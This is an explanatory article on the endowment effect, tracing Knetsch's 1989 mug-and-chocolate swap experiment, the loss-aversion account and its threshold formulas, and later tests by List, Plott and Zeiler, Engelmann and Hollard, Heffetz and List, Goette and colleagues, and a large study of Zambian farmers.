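# Knetsch's mug and chocolate bar experiment and the endowment effect

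## The 1989 experiment and the loss-aversion explanation, 1989 to 1991

The endowment effect is the finding that people value what they own more than they value the same thing unowned. The economist Richard Thaler named it in 1980. Jack Knetsch, an economist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, reported one of the simplest demonstrations in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). He gave every student in one class a coffee mug and every student in another class a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then offered each class the other item in exchange. He found that 89% of the mug owners and 90% of the bar owners kept what they had. Students in a third class, who started with neither item and simply picked one, split almost evenly.

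A person's endowment is the item they receive at the start and may keep or swap. Economists call it an exchange asymmetry when the item people choose depends on which one they received. Here, 89 percent of mug owners chose the mug, compared with 10 percent of bar owners. The size of the asymmetry is the difference, 79 percentage points.

### Indifference curves and what a person owns

People's fondness for things they own conflicts with how consumer theory represents tastes. An indifference curve joins the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. If someone finds three mugs and one bar exactly as good as two mugs and three bars, both combinations lie on the same curve, and the slope between them gives the rate at which that person would trade bars for mugs. Knetsch quoted a standard textbook by James Henderson and Richard Quandt, in which this rate is "the same for movements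 in either direction". Someone who needs at least two bars to give up a mug should therefore be willing to give up as many as two bars to get one.

Economists draw indifference curves without regard to what the person currently owns. Ownership affects the budget, because someone with more to sell can afford more (an income effect), but it does not change how the person ranks the final combinations. A student who would rather leave the classroom with a mug than a chocolate bar should prefer the mug whichever item was on the desk ten minutes earlier. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) pointed out in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that the textbook rule against indifference curves crossing depends on the same assumption.

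By 1989 economists already had reasons to doubt that preferences are independent of ownership, mostly from comparing two prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get an item, and willingness to accept is the least the person would take to give it up. For cheap items the two should be nearly equal, but in surveys they were far apart. Knetsch cited duck hunters who would pay an average of $247 to prevent the destruction of a habitat but would demand $1,044 to accept it. However, answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and sellers and buyers differ in wealth as well as in ownership. Knetsch and Sinden (1984), in *Willingness to Pay and Compensation Demanded*, used real stakes, giving people either a lottery ticket or $2, and very few agreed to trade. A swap of two goods of similar value is a stronger test, since no money changes hands and everyone chooses between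 the same two final outcomes.

### The swap

Knetsch worked with three classes at the University of Victoria. In one, 76 students each received a mug, which they kept while they filled in a short questionnaire. When they had finished, an experimenter held up a 400-gram Swiss chocolate bar and told them for the first time that they could swap the mug for one. Students who wanted the chocolate held up a coloured paper with the word "trade" on it, and one of four experimenters made the swap on the spot.

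In another class, 87 students went through the same steps with the items reversed. The remaining 55 students, in a separate class, chose between a mug and a bar without owning either. The university bookstore sold the mugs for $4.95 and local shops charged around $6 for the bars, so neither was an obvious bargain compared with the other. To trade, students only had to raise a piece of paper.

| Starting position | Students | Chose the mug | Chose the bar |
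|---|---|---|---|
| Owned a mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Owned a chocolate bar | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Owned neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

In head counts, about 17 of the 163 owners traded.

Suppose that tastes are fixed, that nobody finds the two items exactly equal, and that chance alone decides who gets which. If *m* is the share of students who prefer the mug, then a share 1 − *m* of the mug owners should trade for the bar, and a share *m* of the bar owners should trade for the mug. The two trading rates should therefore add up to 100%, whatever *m* is. Based on the choices of students who could pick freely, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the bar owners should have traded. The actual rates were 11% and 10%, which add up to 21%. The 79-point shortfall is again the exchange asymmetry.

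This figure also puts a floor under the number of students who would have kept either item. Picture each student in both positions, once with a mug and once with a bar. A share *M* takes the mug in both cases and a share *B* takes the bar in both. A share *K* keeps whatever it has, and a share *S*, the contrarians, swaps whatever it has. Mug owners who end up with a mug belong to *M* or *K*, so *M* + *K* = 89%. Bar owners who end up with a mug belong to *M* or *S*, so *M* + *S* = 10%. Subtracting gives

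*K* − *S* = 79%.

*K* is at least 79% because *S* cannot be negative, and at most 89% because *M* cannot be negative. These bounds can be calculated even though Knetsch never observed the same student in both positions. If each student is treated as an independent draw, sampling error gives the 79% figure a margin of about nine percentage points either way.

All this leans on the assumptions, and two of them deserve a harder look.

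One assumption is that chance decided who got what, but Knetsch assigned the items to whole classes, which he described only as comparable. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) noted that this method has an advantage: a mug lacks the appeal of a prize when everyone in the room has one. The drawback is that the classes might have differed in their tastes. But it is hard to believe that tastes alone produced these results, because 89% of one class would have had to prefer the mug and 90% of the other the chocolate, at the same university.

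The other assumption, that there were no ties, matters more than it seems to. Haagsma and Mouche (2016), in *On the Endowment Effect in 'Apple-Mars' Experiments*, examined similar swaps of apples for Mars bars and observed that someone who finds the two items equally good has no reason to trade. If a share *n* of the students is indifferent and all of them keep what they were given, the trading rates add up to 1 − *n* instead of 1. To explain Knetsch's result this way, *n* would have to be 79%. The even split among the free choosers does not exclude that, because indifferent people still pick one item when they have to choose. Indifference cannot easily explain a large gap in prices, however, because an indifferent student would trade the mug for the bar and a few cents.

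In the article's other test, Knetsch gave 41 students at Simon Fraser University two 100-gram chocolate bars each and asked for the smallest sum they would accept for the pair. Another 39 students received two dollar bills and stated the smallest number of bars they would accept for the money. A randomly drawn card set the terms of trade. A student's stated minimum determined only whether they traded, not the price, so an honest answer was the best one. Knetsch used a practice round to check that students understood this, and he stopped the exercise in four groups where too many got it wrong.

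Owners of the chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, while students who started with money valued it at about $0.90. Of the chocolate owners, 95% valued a bar at a dollar or more, compared with 33% of the others. The chocolate owners had to answer in whole dollars, and rounding up pushes their average somewhat above their true minimum, so the two-to-one ratio is less reliable than the direction of the difference. Still, indifference alone cannot explain a gap this wide.

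### Markets for mugs and tokens

Kahneman and colleagues wrote in 1991 that demonstrations like these "did not settle the matter". Some economists expected the behaviour to disappear in a real market, where people get practice and feedback. Peter Knez, Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams had suggested in 1985 that people keep using sensible bargaining habits in situations where they don't help. On this account, sellers learn to ask for more than an item is worth to them, buyers learn to offer less, and both keep doing so when an experimenter asks for an honest figure. Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze had reported in 1987 that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank as people gained experience in a market.

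So Knetsch joined Thaler and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to run experimental markets. They also wanted to test the Coase theorem, the proposition that when people can bargain and trade at no cost, who owns something at first does not affect who ends up with it, income effects aside.

The main experiment used 44 Cornell University students and began with a control in which half of them received a token each. Each student's form stated how much the experimenters would pay that student for a token, from $0.25 to $8.75. Students marked whether they would trade at each of a series of prices, and the experimenters then found the price at which supply met demand. The tokens had no sentimental value, and students showed no reluctance to part with them. Over three rounds they made 12, 11 and 10 trades, when the expected number was 11 each time, and the prices were exactly as expected.

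The experimenters next used Cornell coffee mugs, which the bookstore sold for $6. They put one in front of every second student, 22 in all, and ran four rounds of trading under nearly the same rules, then picked one round at random to count for real. On average, half of the students who like mugs most will start without one. They should buy from students who like mugs less, so about half of the 22 mugs should change hands. The experimenters then repeated the exercise with boxed ballpoint pens priced at $3.98.

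| Object | Expected trades per round | Actual trades by round | Median buyer's limit | Median seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $2.25 to $2.75 | $5.25 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $0.75 | $1.75 to $2.50 |

The price of a mug settled between $4.25 and $4.75, above what the typical buyer would pay and below what the typical owner would accept. Across four such experiments, the token markets produced 91% of the expected trades and the markets for goods produced 31%.

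The token trials help rule out confusion about the forms or a habit of haggling, since either should have reduced trade in tokens as well. Students might still have been trying to influence the mug price, so Kahneman and colleagues ran another version in which a random draw set the price, and the instructions told students this. Students made six trades where 14.5 were expected. The median seller wanted $5.75, while the median buyer was willing to pay $2.25.

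The tokens cannot control for uncertainty about what a good is worth. A token's value is printed on a form, whereas a student has to work out the value of a mug. The experimenters acknowledged that this ambiguity is necessary for a gap to appear, though they did not think it sufficient. The token markets therefore do little to answer an economist who suspects that people are unsure of their own valuations or have incomplete preferences over mugs and money.

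The evidence on learning is a bit more mixed than the 1990 conclusions suggest. Kahneman and colleagues found no systematic change over repeated rounds, which is plainly right for the Cornell mug market. But in a series of five mug markets with about 74 students at Simon Fraser, the median seller's price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 times the median buyer's price. Trades rose only from 6 to 8, still well below the roughly 18 expected.

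### Reluctance to sell

Trades could be scarce because owners will not sell or because buyers will not pay. To distinguish between these explanations, Kahneman and colleagues divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers owned a mug, and buyers could purchase one with their own money. Choosers had no mug and, for each price on a list, chose between receiving a mug and receiving that amount in cash.

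Sellers and choosers face the same decision. At any given price, each leaves with either a mug or that amount of money, so a difference in wealth cannot explain a difference in their answers. The median seller asked for $7.12, while the median chooser switched to cash at $3.12 and the median buyer would pay $2.87. In a repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, the experimenters left the price tags on the mugs, and the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

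Most of the gap, then, comes from owners, who might hold out because the mug has become more attractive to them. George Loewenstein and Kahneman tested this with a class of 63 students, in work that Kahneman and colleagues summarised in 1991. Half of the class received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. When asked to rank six possible gifts, the pen owners did not rate the pen any higher than the others did. But when offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners took the pen, compared with 24% of the others. This 32-point difference is much smaller than Knetsch's 79 points, but owning the pen still seems to have made it harder to give up without making it more appealing.

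### Loss aversion as a trading rule

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, would produce this pattern. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky had introduced the idea in 1979 to explain choices between gambles. It depends on a reference point, the state from which a person counts gains and losses. For a student who has just received a mug, the natural reference point is having the mug, so trading means losing a mug and gaining a bar, and the loss weighs more. For a student who has received a bar, trading means losing the bar and gaining a mug. A student who owns neither compares two gains, so loss aversion does not affect the choice.

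This loss-aversion account can be written as a rule. Let *u*(old) stand for how good the person finds the item in hand, and *u*(new) for how good the person finds the item on offer. Keeping the old item gives *u*(old), with no gain or loss. Swapping gives *u*(new) for the plain enjoyment of the new item, plus η*u*(new) for the sense of gain, minus ηλ*u*(old) for the sense of loss. Here λ is the weight on losses relative to gains, and η is the weight of gains and losses as a whole relative to plain enjoyment. Swapping is at least as good as keeping when

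(1 + η) *u*(new) ≥ (1 + ηλ) *u*(old).

So the person swaps only if the new item is worth at least *k* times the old one, where

*k* = (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η).

Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, derived the threshold in this form from a model that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin published in 2006. The original version, by Tversky and Kahneman (1991), extended loss aversion from gambles to ordinary consumer choice. It had no separate term for plain enjoyment, and hence no η, as O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) noted in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*. Without that term, the threshold is λ.

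If λ = 2 and η = 1, then *k* is 1.5, and a student who is given the mug keeps it even if they find the bar 1.3 times as good. The same student would also keep the bar if given that instead. If losses weigh no more than gains (λ = 1), *k* is 1 and the student takes the item they prefer, whichever one they were given, as in the standard theory.

More generally, anyone who finds the bar more than 1/*k* times but less than *k* times as good as the mug will keep whichever they receive first. If *k* is 1.5, that range is from two thirds to one and a half. For the account to explain Knetsch's results, about 79% or more of the students must have been in the range. The swap alone cannot show whether this was because *k* was large or because most of them cared little which item they had.

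The sellers' and choosers' prices give some help in estimating *k*. Under the rule, a chooser switches to cash at the mug's plain value, and a seller demands *k* times that. Dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a *k* of about 2.3 at Simon Fraser and 2.0 in British Columbia, which would widen the zone to roughly between half as good and twice as good. These values are close to the ratio of about two to one that Kahneman and colleagues cited for small and moderate gains and losses of money.

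The evidence from buyers is less consistent. If handing over money counts as a loss, buyers should offer far less than choosers. At Simon Fraser they offered nearly the same, and the experimenters concluded that people do not treat money spent on normal purchases as a loss. But at the University of British Columbia, buyers offered $2.00 against the choosers' $3.50, which suggests some reluctance to pay.

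Kahneman and colleagues wrote that if the loss-aversion account is right, economists would have to replace a stable ranking of outcomes with one that depends on the current reference point. Each reference point would then have its own set of indifference curves, and curves that start from different endowments could cross. Knetsch had traced such a crossing in 1990 by giving some students five pens and others $4.50, then making each student a series of offers. The students who started with pens valued them at more money than those who started with cash did.

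Under this revised theory, people would still trade, but less than economists had assumed, and they would be reluctant to part with only some of the things they own. Nobody feels a loss when exchanging a $5 bill for $6, and a shopkeeper does not experience selling a mug as a loss. Kahneman and colleagues expected the effect for goods that owners hold for use and cannot easily replace, and saw no general reason to expect it for goods held for sale.

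## Tests of procedure and trading experience, 2003 to 2011

If owners feel no loss in parting with goods they hold for sale, regular traders should swap more readily than other people. The economist John List tested this at a sports-card show, in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave 74 dealers and 74 visitors one of two pieces of sports memorabilia for filling in a short survey, then offered to exchange it for the other piece. Because chance decided who got which item, about half of the owners should have traded if ownership made no difference. Among the dealers 45% did, compared with 23% of the visitors. Of the 30 visitors who made six or more trades a month, 14 swapped, compared with 3 of the 44 who made fewer.

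Dealers may see memorabilia as stock, so List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, repeated Knetsch's choice between mugs and chocolate bars with people from the sports-card market. The experiment was part of a study of more than 375 people. Card dealers do not stock mugs, but the result was similar to that for memorabilia. Heavy traders, defined here as those who made eleven or more trades a month, showed little exchange asymmetry, while less experienced people tended to keep what they had.

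These results don't establish that trading makes people less reluctant to part with their possessions. People who part with things easily will probably enjoy card shows and trade often at them, so List may have found people who were never reluctant.

To deal with this objection, List (2011), in a second paper, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people trading experience himself. At a show near Chicago in September 2007, he recruited 60 people who normally made no trades and ran the usual swap with each of them. He divided them into two equal groups according to the hour they reached his table. One group received nothing extra. The other received about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, which List had picked after asking the dealers at the show what they would want, and earned a ticket for a lottery with a $500 prize for every trade they made in the market. He repeated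 the swap with the same people in December and February, using new items each time.

| Group | Traded in September | Traded in December | Traded in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added experience | 4 of 30 (13%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Encouraged to trade | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |

Assuming half of each group started with each item, the exchange asymmetry fell from 80 points in September to −10 in February in the encouraged group, and from 73 to 59 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a February difference this large less than one time in a hundred, so self-selection cannot be the whole explanation.

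List raised the possibility that the group he had rewarded for trading over six months may have felt that trading was the proper thing to do when they came back to his table. The design cannot separate this effect from learning.

The trading rate also does not measure what people learned. List's 2004 study had found that the difference lay mainly in selling, as experienced people were more willing to part with what they owned. In a separate study of prices from the same year, experienced people asked about $17 less than inexperienced people did, but offered only $2 to $4 more. List thought this fitted the idea that people overestimate how much giving something up will hurt, which the psychologist Deborah Kermer and colleagues had tested in 2006. If that is right, inexperienced owners do act on loss aversion, but they overestimate the loss, and a few painless trades might correct this.

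### Gifts, signals and raised hands

Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the experimenters had caused much of the reluctance to trade. In *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory and Prospect Theory?* (2007), they accepted that people in these experiments trade too little but disputed the loss-aversion explanation, which they called "endowment effect theory". They wanted to find out whether people with ordinary, stable preferences would also keep what they had been given if the procedure gave them a reason to.

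If an experimenter calls the mug a gift, a student who trades it is returning a gift to the person who gave it. The student might prefer the other item and still keep the mug to avoid giving offence. This student has a stable ranking, with the mug above the combination of the other item and some embarrassment.

Students may also take the experimenter's choice of item as a sign of quality. Few know exactly what a mug is worth, and a student who receives one may assume that the experimenter picked it because it is the better item. A student who receives a pen would assume the same about the pen. The two students would then rank the items differently even without loss aversion. An experimenter can remove this clue by choosing the item at random and telling the students so.

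Emphasis on ownership is harder to classify, and much of the later debate was about how to classify it. Repeatedly telling a student that the mug is theirs might come across as a hint to keep it. But on the loss-aversion account, ownership sets the reference point, so a procedure that plays it down may remove what the experiment is meant to test.

Position matters for more mundane reasons. If the mug is on the desk and the alternative is at the front of the room, keeping the mug takes no effort, and the student has had longer to look at it. A small inconvenience is enough to keep a student from trading if they hardly care which item they take home.

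When students raise their hands to trade, each can see what the others are doing, and a student who is unsure may copy them. If few hands go up at first, few may follow. This concern also applies to Knetsch's experiment, where students had to hold up a coloured paper. If they copied each other, their choices were not independent, and the margin of nine points around Knetsch's figure of 79 would be too narrow.

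Plott and Zeiler used mugs and pens, and varied the procedure across five treatments:

| Treatment | Mug owners who chose the mug | Pen owners who chose the mug | Exchange asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84% | 28% | 56 points |
| Transaction costs | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Standard procedures | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Loss emphasis | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Full controls | 54% | 67% | −13 points |

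With the full controls in place, pen owners were more likely to choose the mug than mug owners were. Based on their data, Plott and Zeiler rejected the loss-aversion account in favour of procedural explanations.

The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the table supports. The groups were small, so the results in the lower rows are imprecise. If each group had 30 students, for example, the 69-point drop between the baseline and the full controls would have a margin of error of about 32 points. Chance could not plausibly explain a drop that large, so procedure clearly matters. But the margin of error on the −13 would be about 25 points, which leaves room for a modest asymmetry in the usual direction. The changes from 22 to 15 to 8 points would be well within the margin of error.

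Plott and Zeiler also changed the controls several at a time. The table shows that the changes together made a difference, but not how much of it came from the gift language and how much from, say, the position of the item. This is a limitation because the suspected influences have different implications. Reluctance to offend an experimenter has little bearing on a market between strangers, while uncertainty about quality is common in markets.

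Plott and Zeiler described their standard-procedures treatment as the closest to Knetsch's experiment, but it produced a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with his 79. The full controls cannot explain this difference, because that treatment did not include them. The obvious candidate is the choice of goods. Knetsch's free choosers split almost evenly between mugs and chocolate, whereas 62% of the pen owners in the standard-procedures treatment gave up a pen for a mug.

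When one good is much more popular than the other, there is less room for an asymmetry under any theory. If most students much prefer the mug to the pen, loss aversion can change few of their choices, and the asymmetry will be small even if losses weigh twice as much as gains. The mug's popularity also seems to have varied between treatments. Averaged across mug owners and pen owners, the share choosing the mug was 56% in the baseline and 78% in the loss-emphasis treatment. Some of the change down the last column may therefore come from differences in taste between the groups.

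### Did the students feel they owned the item?

A defender of the loss-aversion account could say that the controls also weakened the students' sense of ownership. A student who has both items within reach and knows that chance picked the mug may not yet think of it as a possession, and so would be in much the same position as Knetsch's third class, who owned neither item.

Plott and Zeiler addressed this with the loss-emphasis treatment, in which the experimenters stressed that the item belonged to the student and that trading meant giving it up. This should have made the reference point clear, but the asymmetry was only 8 points. That result is the strongest evidence in the table against the loss-aversion account, because the treatment was designed to favor it. However, the popularity of the mug weakens this evidence. Only 26% of pen owners kept their pens, so at most 26% of the students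 would have kept whichever item they received. The treatment therefore could not have reproduced anything like Knetsch's result, whatever the students felt about losses.

Knetsch and Wong (2009), in *The endowment effect and the reference state*, reported new experiments supporting the view that the economic environment affects what people perceive as their reference point, and so how they value things. They concluded that when the asymmetry disappears, the more likely cause is that the conditions have weakened people's sense of a reference point. They added that such conditions do not closely resemble those in which people normally value things.

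That last remark has some merit, because people outside a laboratory rarely acquire something by a coin toss with the alternative in front of them. They buy things or receive them from someone they know, and then own them for some time. But this doesn't settle the dispute over what causes the endowment effect. If people keep a vase they dislike because their aunt gave it to them, their reluctance to trade it is real and economists should allow for it, but it comes from manners rather than loss aversion.

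Plott and Zeiler objected to this defence. If supporters of the loss-aversion account can count every asymmetry as confirmation and attribute every missing one to a context that failed to set the reference point, no experiment can count against the account.

The objection is right about explanations that people produce after seeing the data. It is less convincing against the reference-point account itself, because a researcher can say in advance which conditions will move the reference point, change only those, and see whether choices change as predicted. Knetsch and Wong drew on Kőszegi and Rabin's model, which makes such tests possible by tying the reference point to expectations. The procedural explanations would benefit from the same approach. When five suspected influences are tested in bundles, supporters can easily credit a different one after each result.

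Plott and Zeiler were involved in a separate dispute about buying and selling prices. In 2005 they had reported that the gap between these prices disappeared for mugs when they trained students in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) confirmed this for mugs but found that a gap remained for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory* that their purpose had been to examine published experiments on consumption goods such as mugs and candy bars.

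### Forced trades

The economists Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard asked why List's traders needed so much experience for it to help, since swapping one object for another requires no calculation or guesswork about rivals. The traders in List's 2003 study needed six or more trades a month, typically over several years. When List ran four swaps a week apart with the same people, the asymmetry shrank but did not disappear.

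List had suggested that experienced traders may be more certain of their preferences or of what goods are worth. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, thought this plausible for collectors' items but not for List's mugs and chocolate bars, since years of dealing in baseball cards should not make anyone better at deciding whether they want chocolate.

They therefore separated two kinds of uncertainty. Choice uncertainty covers everything that makes the items hard to rank, including doubts about their quality and vague or incomplete preferences. Trade uncertainty concerns the act of trading. A person may suspect a catch, dislike dealing with the other party or worry about giving offence. Plott and Zeiler's gift explanation falls under trade uncertainty.

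Because experimenters choose items of similar value, a little uncertainty about trading can prevent many trades. Suppose a student values a mug at $5.00 and a chocolate bar at $5.40, and vaguely feels that trading carries a cost or risk worth 50 cents. The student would keep whichever item they started with. A loss-averse student with the same valuations and a threshold *k* of 1.1 would make the same choices, since the bar would have to be worth $5.50 to justify giving up the mug, so an experimenter could not distinguish the two students from one round of trading.

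A person who overestimates the risks of trading can find this out only by trading. But they will trade only when the gain looks large, so they learn little about the close cases. On this view, people learn little from a free market. Whatever they do learn about trading should carry over from cards to mugs, as it seemed to in List's experiments.

Engelmann and Hollard tested the idea in April 2007 with 74 people, mostly economics students, at a university in Martinique. Participants had three five-minute trading rounds. In the first, each person drew a card and received a package of either coffee or rice. Later rounds used crisps and cola, then notepads and pens. In two of the four sessions, people could choose whether to trade. In the other two, they could take an item home only if it was not the type they had started with, so anyone who failed to trade left the round with nothing. In the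 later rounds, the experimenters also handed out slightly more of one item than the other to pressure people to find a partner quickly.

Afterwards, as a reward for filling in a survey, everyone received either a rewritable DVD or a package of copy paper. Each person then went alone into an adjacent room, where an experimenter offered to swap it for the other item. This time there was no penalty for refusing and nobody to imitate. The people who had traded freely still showed a clear exchange asymmetry, but those who had been through the forced rounds showed none.

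This is good evidence that a short period of forced trading can remove the reluctance to trade, and that free trading of the same length doesn't. Both groups had handled the same goods, so practice at ranking them cannot easily explain the difference. Engelmann and Hollard concluded that trade uncertainty causes a large part of the asymmetry, possibly more than choice uncertainty does.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone in a session received the same final item, so each combination of treatment and item was tested in a single session of 16 to 20 people, and a peculiarity of that session could be mistaken for a treatment effect. List's worry about his own experiment also applies here, because people who have just lost things for failing to trade may conclude that the experimenters want them to trade.

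The results can also be read as consistent with loss aversion. Forced traders gave up one possession after another and may have discovered that they hardly minded, as Kermer and colleagues' work would suggest. They would then have stopped overestimating the loss, whatever they had believed about the risks of trading. Engelmann and Hollard's design controls for practice at choosing between goods, but it does not separate learning about the risks of trading from learning how little it hurts to give something up.

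## Expectations and larger samples, 2011 to 2026

The dispute over Plott and Zeiler's controls was partly about what sets a person's reference point. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person expects to have. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, quote Kőszegi and Rabin's definition of it as the "probabilistic beliefs she held in the recent past about outcomes". Under this definition, a student who owns a mug but fully expects to swap it for chocolate would feel little loss in swapping. The idea would also explain why List's card dealers traded so readily, since dealers expect to part with whatever they acquire.

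Experimenters can test this proposal by changing people's chances of trading while leaving the items alone.

### Adding expectations to the threshold

Under the original rule, a person swaps only if the new item is at least *k* times as good as the old one. To add expectations, let *p* be the chance that the experimenter will allow a swap, and suppose the person plans to swap if they can. They then expect to end up with the new item with probability *p* and with the old one with probability 1 − *p*. When the offer comes, they compare each outcome with both expectations. Swapping gives

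*u*(new) + (1 − *p*)η[*u*(new) − λ*u*(old)],

because the person feels a gain and a loss only to the extent that they expected to keep the old item. Keeping gives

*u*(old) + *p*η[*u*(old) − λ*u*(new)],

because the person now misses out on a new item that they partly expected. Fehr and Kübler rearranged these terms to show that the person will swap if the new item is at least *k*(*p*) times as good as the old one, where

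*k*(*p*) = [1 + η(*p* + (1 − *p*)λ)] / [1 + η(1 − *p* + *p*λ)].

With λ = 2 and η = 1, this threshold is 1.5 at *p* = 0, as before. It falls to 1 at *p* = 0.5 and to two thirds at *p* = 1. Someone certain of swapping would do so even for a slightly worse item, because keeping the old one would feel like a loss.

The formula gives the condition for a plan to swap to be self-consistent, meaning that a person who makes the plan will carry it out. It does not show whether anyone will make the plan. With the same values, a plan to keep the old item is also self-consistent whenever the new one is less than 1.5 times as good, however large *p* is, because a person who expects to keep the old item uses it as their reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that people choose the self-consistent plan with the highest expected utility. Under that stricter rule, the threshold for swapping stays at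 1.5 until *p* reaches 0.8 and then falls to 1 at *p* = 1.

If the rule lets people settle on any self-consistent plan, participants in the experiments can ignore a better chance of trading without contradicting the theory. Only the stricter rule requires them to respond to it.

### Laboratory tests

Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster (2011) found what the stricter rule predicts. According to Heffetz and List, Ericson and Fuster gave 45 people a mug and tossed a coin to decide whether each would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to swap it for a pen. Of those with the small chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 44% of those with the large chance. If the groups were about equal in size, this 33-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points.

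With another 63 people, Ericson and Fuster assigned the chances of a swap out of the participants' sight, and the result reversed. This time 38% kept the mug when the chance of swapping was small and 71% when it was large. People may have taken a small chance of getting the pen as a sign that the pen was valuable, an inference of the kind Plott and Zeiler had warned about. The visible coin toss in the first experiment removes that clue, so its result is the better test of expectations. But the reversal shows how easily a procedural detail can outweigh the effect of expectations.

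Ori Heffetz and John List removed ownership altogether. They sat 102 people in front of a mug and a pen, and each person tossed a coin that assigned them one of the two. In one condition, people had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned item and a 1% chance of receiving whichever item they chose. In the other, these chances were reversed. Everyone made a choice before learning whether it would count. In a quiz to check that people understood the odds, 94 of the 102 answered both questions correctly at the first attempt.

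The coin had some influence, since 80% of people assigned the mug chose the mug, compared with 67% of people assigned the pen. But the gap was 8 points among people who were almost certain to receive the assigned item and 17 points among people who were almost certain to have a free choice. If expectations caused the gap, it should have been larger in the first group. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, so Heffetz and List ran a second experiment with 434 people. The differences were again small, and many were in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted.

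Expectations alone, then, do not seem to reproduce Knetsch's result, but they might still matter for things people already own, as in Ericson and Fuster's experiment.

In *Randomizing Endowments*, Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014) identified a weakness in both designs. A person who expects to keep an item can do so whatever the chance of being able to trade, so varying that chance does not affect the people who produce the asymmetry. The researchers therefore introduced forced exchange. In a large economics class at the University of Lausanne, they gave some students a mug and others 10 Swiss francs, and asked for selling and buying prices. They told the students that, with a stated probability, the exchange would go ahead at the market price whatever they had answered.

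An owner who wants to keep the mug now has to expect to lose it with that probability. The seller's price should follow the formula for *k*(*p*), with *p* as the chance of forced exchange. If λ = 2 and η = 1, the seller's price should fall from 1.5 times the mug's plain value at *p* = 0 to the plain value at *p* = 0.5, while the buyer's price should rise from two thirds of the plain value to the same level. The gap should vanish at *p* = 0.5 because sellers and buyers then have identical expectations. At *p* = 0.75, buyers should offer more than sellers ask.

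| Chance of forced exchange | Sellers' average price (francs) | Buyers' average price (francs) | Gap (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.96 | 4.45 | 2.51 |
| 25% | 7.06 | 3.65 | 3.41 |
| 50% | 6.40 | 3.73 | 2.67 |
| 75% | 7.07 | 4.08 | 2.99 |

The gap between sellers' and buyers' prices barely changed. Goette and colleagues then ran more versions of the experiment, bringing the total to 930 students. When they explained the forced exchange before showing anyone a mug, buyers raised their prices as the chance of an exchange increased, but only by about half as much as the theory predicts. Sellers still asked for more than buyers would pay.

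This result is more damaging to the theory than Heffetz and List's, because even the looser version rules out a gap at 50%. Goette and colleagues suggested that people may fail to foresee how their feelings of gain and loss will change with the odds. If so, people could still feel losses relative to expectations, but the theory would have to drop its assumption that they plan for those feelings correctly.

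### Farmers in Zambia

Other researchers repeated Knetsch's simple swap with far larger samples. In *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) analysed 5,842 decisions by farmers in Zambia. Their 2020 working paper of the same title described the sample as 3,059 farmers, whom interviewers visited up to three times over 14 months. In 670 of the 5,842 decisions, farmers picked an item. In the remaining 5,172, the interviewer gave them one item partway through a household survey, as payment for their time, and offered to swap it at the end. About 35% traded.

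| Items | Traded | Exchange asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Washing powder or salt | 34% | 31 points |
| Washing powder or cash | 36% | 26 points |
| Cup or spoon | 30% | 37 points |
| Solar lamp or cash | 44% | 12 points |

In Plott and Zeiler's data, the asymmetry was small and the mug was much more popular than the pen. When most people prefer the same item, the asymmetry may shrink, but it need not disappear. In Zambia, three quarters of the farmers who could choose freely took the cup over the spoon, yet this pair produced the largest asymmetry of the four.

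Fehr and colleagues also varied several of the procedures that Plott and Zeiler had suspected:

- To rule out the item as a signal of quality, some interviewers assigned it by a coin toss or a draw from a bag in front of the farmer.
- To weaken attachment, some gave the farmer the item only about five minutes before the offer instead of an hour, or handed over a voucher in its place.
- To reverse any pressure from good manners, some asked whether the farmer would be willing to trade, as though trading were a favour to the interviewer.
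- To change expectations, some announced the offer in advance.

None of these changes had a clear effect. The largest difference was a 6.5-point increase in trading, in a raw comparison, when the short delay was combined with the voucher. After adjustment for the survey round, the increase was smaller and within sampling error.

These results are evidence against any single procedure being the main cause, which Plott and Zeiler could not test because they applied their controls together. However, no farmer received all the controls at once, and even the standard version removed some of the obstacles in Knetsch's classroom. The interviewer asked each farmer at home, so nobody had to raise a hand or walk across a room.

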